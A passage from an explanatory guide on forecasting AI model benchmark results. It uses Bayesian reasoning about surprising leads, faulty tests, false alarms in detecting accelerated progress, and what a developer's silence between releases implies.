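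A huge lead can also come from a faulty test, such as one with leaked questions or a harness that suits only one model. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the comparison went badly wrong, in which case its error has a standard deviation of 15 points. A 20-point lead then raises the chance of a faulty comparison to 70%, and the estimated gap is only 3.6 points.

The forecaster should therefore look mainly at whether other testers get the same result. If independent tests with private questions confirm the lead, a breakthrough becomes the better explanation. Until then, a very large lead may justify a smaller change than the simple formula gives.

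OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, is an example of a large surprise. When it came out in December 2024, it led the best available rival model by 8.2 points, based on Epoch AI's December 2025 table. That lead is twice the typical gap between leading developers a year later, so it is unusual but not impossible under a normal curve. Ten weeks after o1's release, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within a point of it. A breakthrough can therefore create a large gap that closes quickly if rivals can learn the method.

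Breakthroughs can also change the pace of the whole field. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend in the best scores up to early September 2024, just before the first reasoning models came out. Their forecast slightly underestimated the next year's models. Someone who used it to judge a single company might have mistaken progress that every leading developer was making for that company's own advantage.

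It is also easy to see a breakthrough where there isn't one. Ho and colleagues built a method for detecting when AI progress has sped up and tested it on simulated data in which progress had not sped up. It raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If progress sped up in one period out of ten and the method detected every speedup, only 23% of its alarms would be correct.

### A developer that releases nothing

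A developer's silence is evidence too, once it has lasted longer than usual. Suppose Birch normally releases a model every four months, and four months pass without one. Beforehand, the forecaster thought there was a 70% chance that Birch's work was on schedule and a 30% chance that it was in trouble. The chance of no release in that time is 20% if Birch is on schedule and 70% if it is in trouble. The chance of trouble is now

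(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 60%.

One month of silence would have meant almost nothing, because a release was unlikely on either hypothesis.

This calculation would give a different result if it included the possibility that Birch has a strong model but is holding it back, perhaps for safety tests.

| Explanation | Chance before | Chance of no release | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
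| On schedule | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| In trouble | 20% | 70% | 35% |
| Holding back a strong model | 20% | 70% | 35% |

Suppose Birch's underlying level is 4 points lower than expected if it is in trouble and 4 points higher if it is holding back a strong model. The average estimate then doesn't move, but the standard deviation rises from 2.5 points to 3.3. The forecaster should therefore become less certain about Birch and give more weight to its next release.

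Both kinds of silence occurred in 2026, when Google dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.
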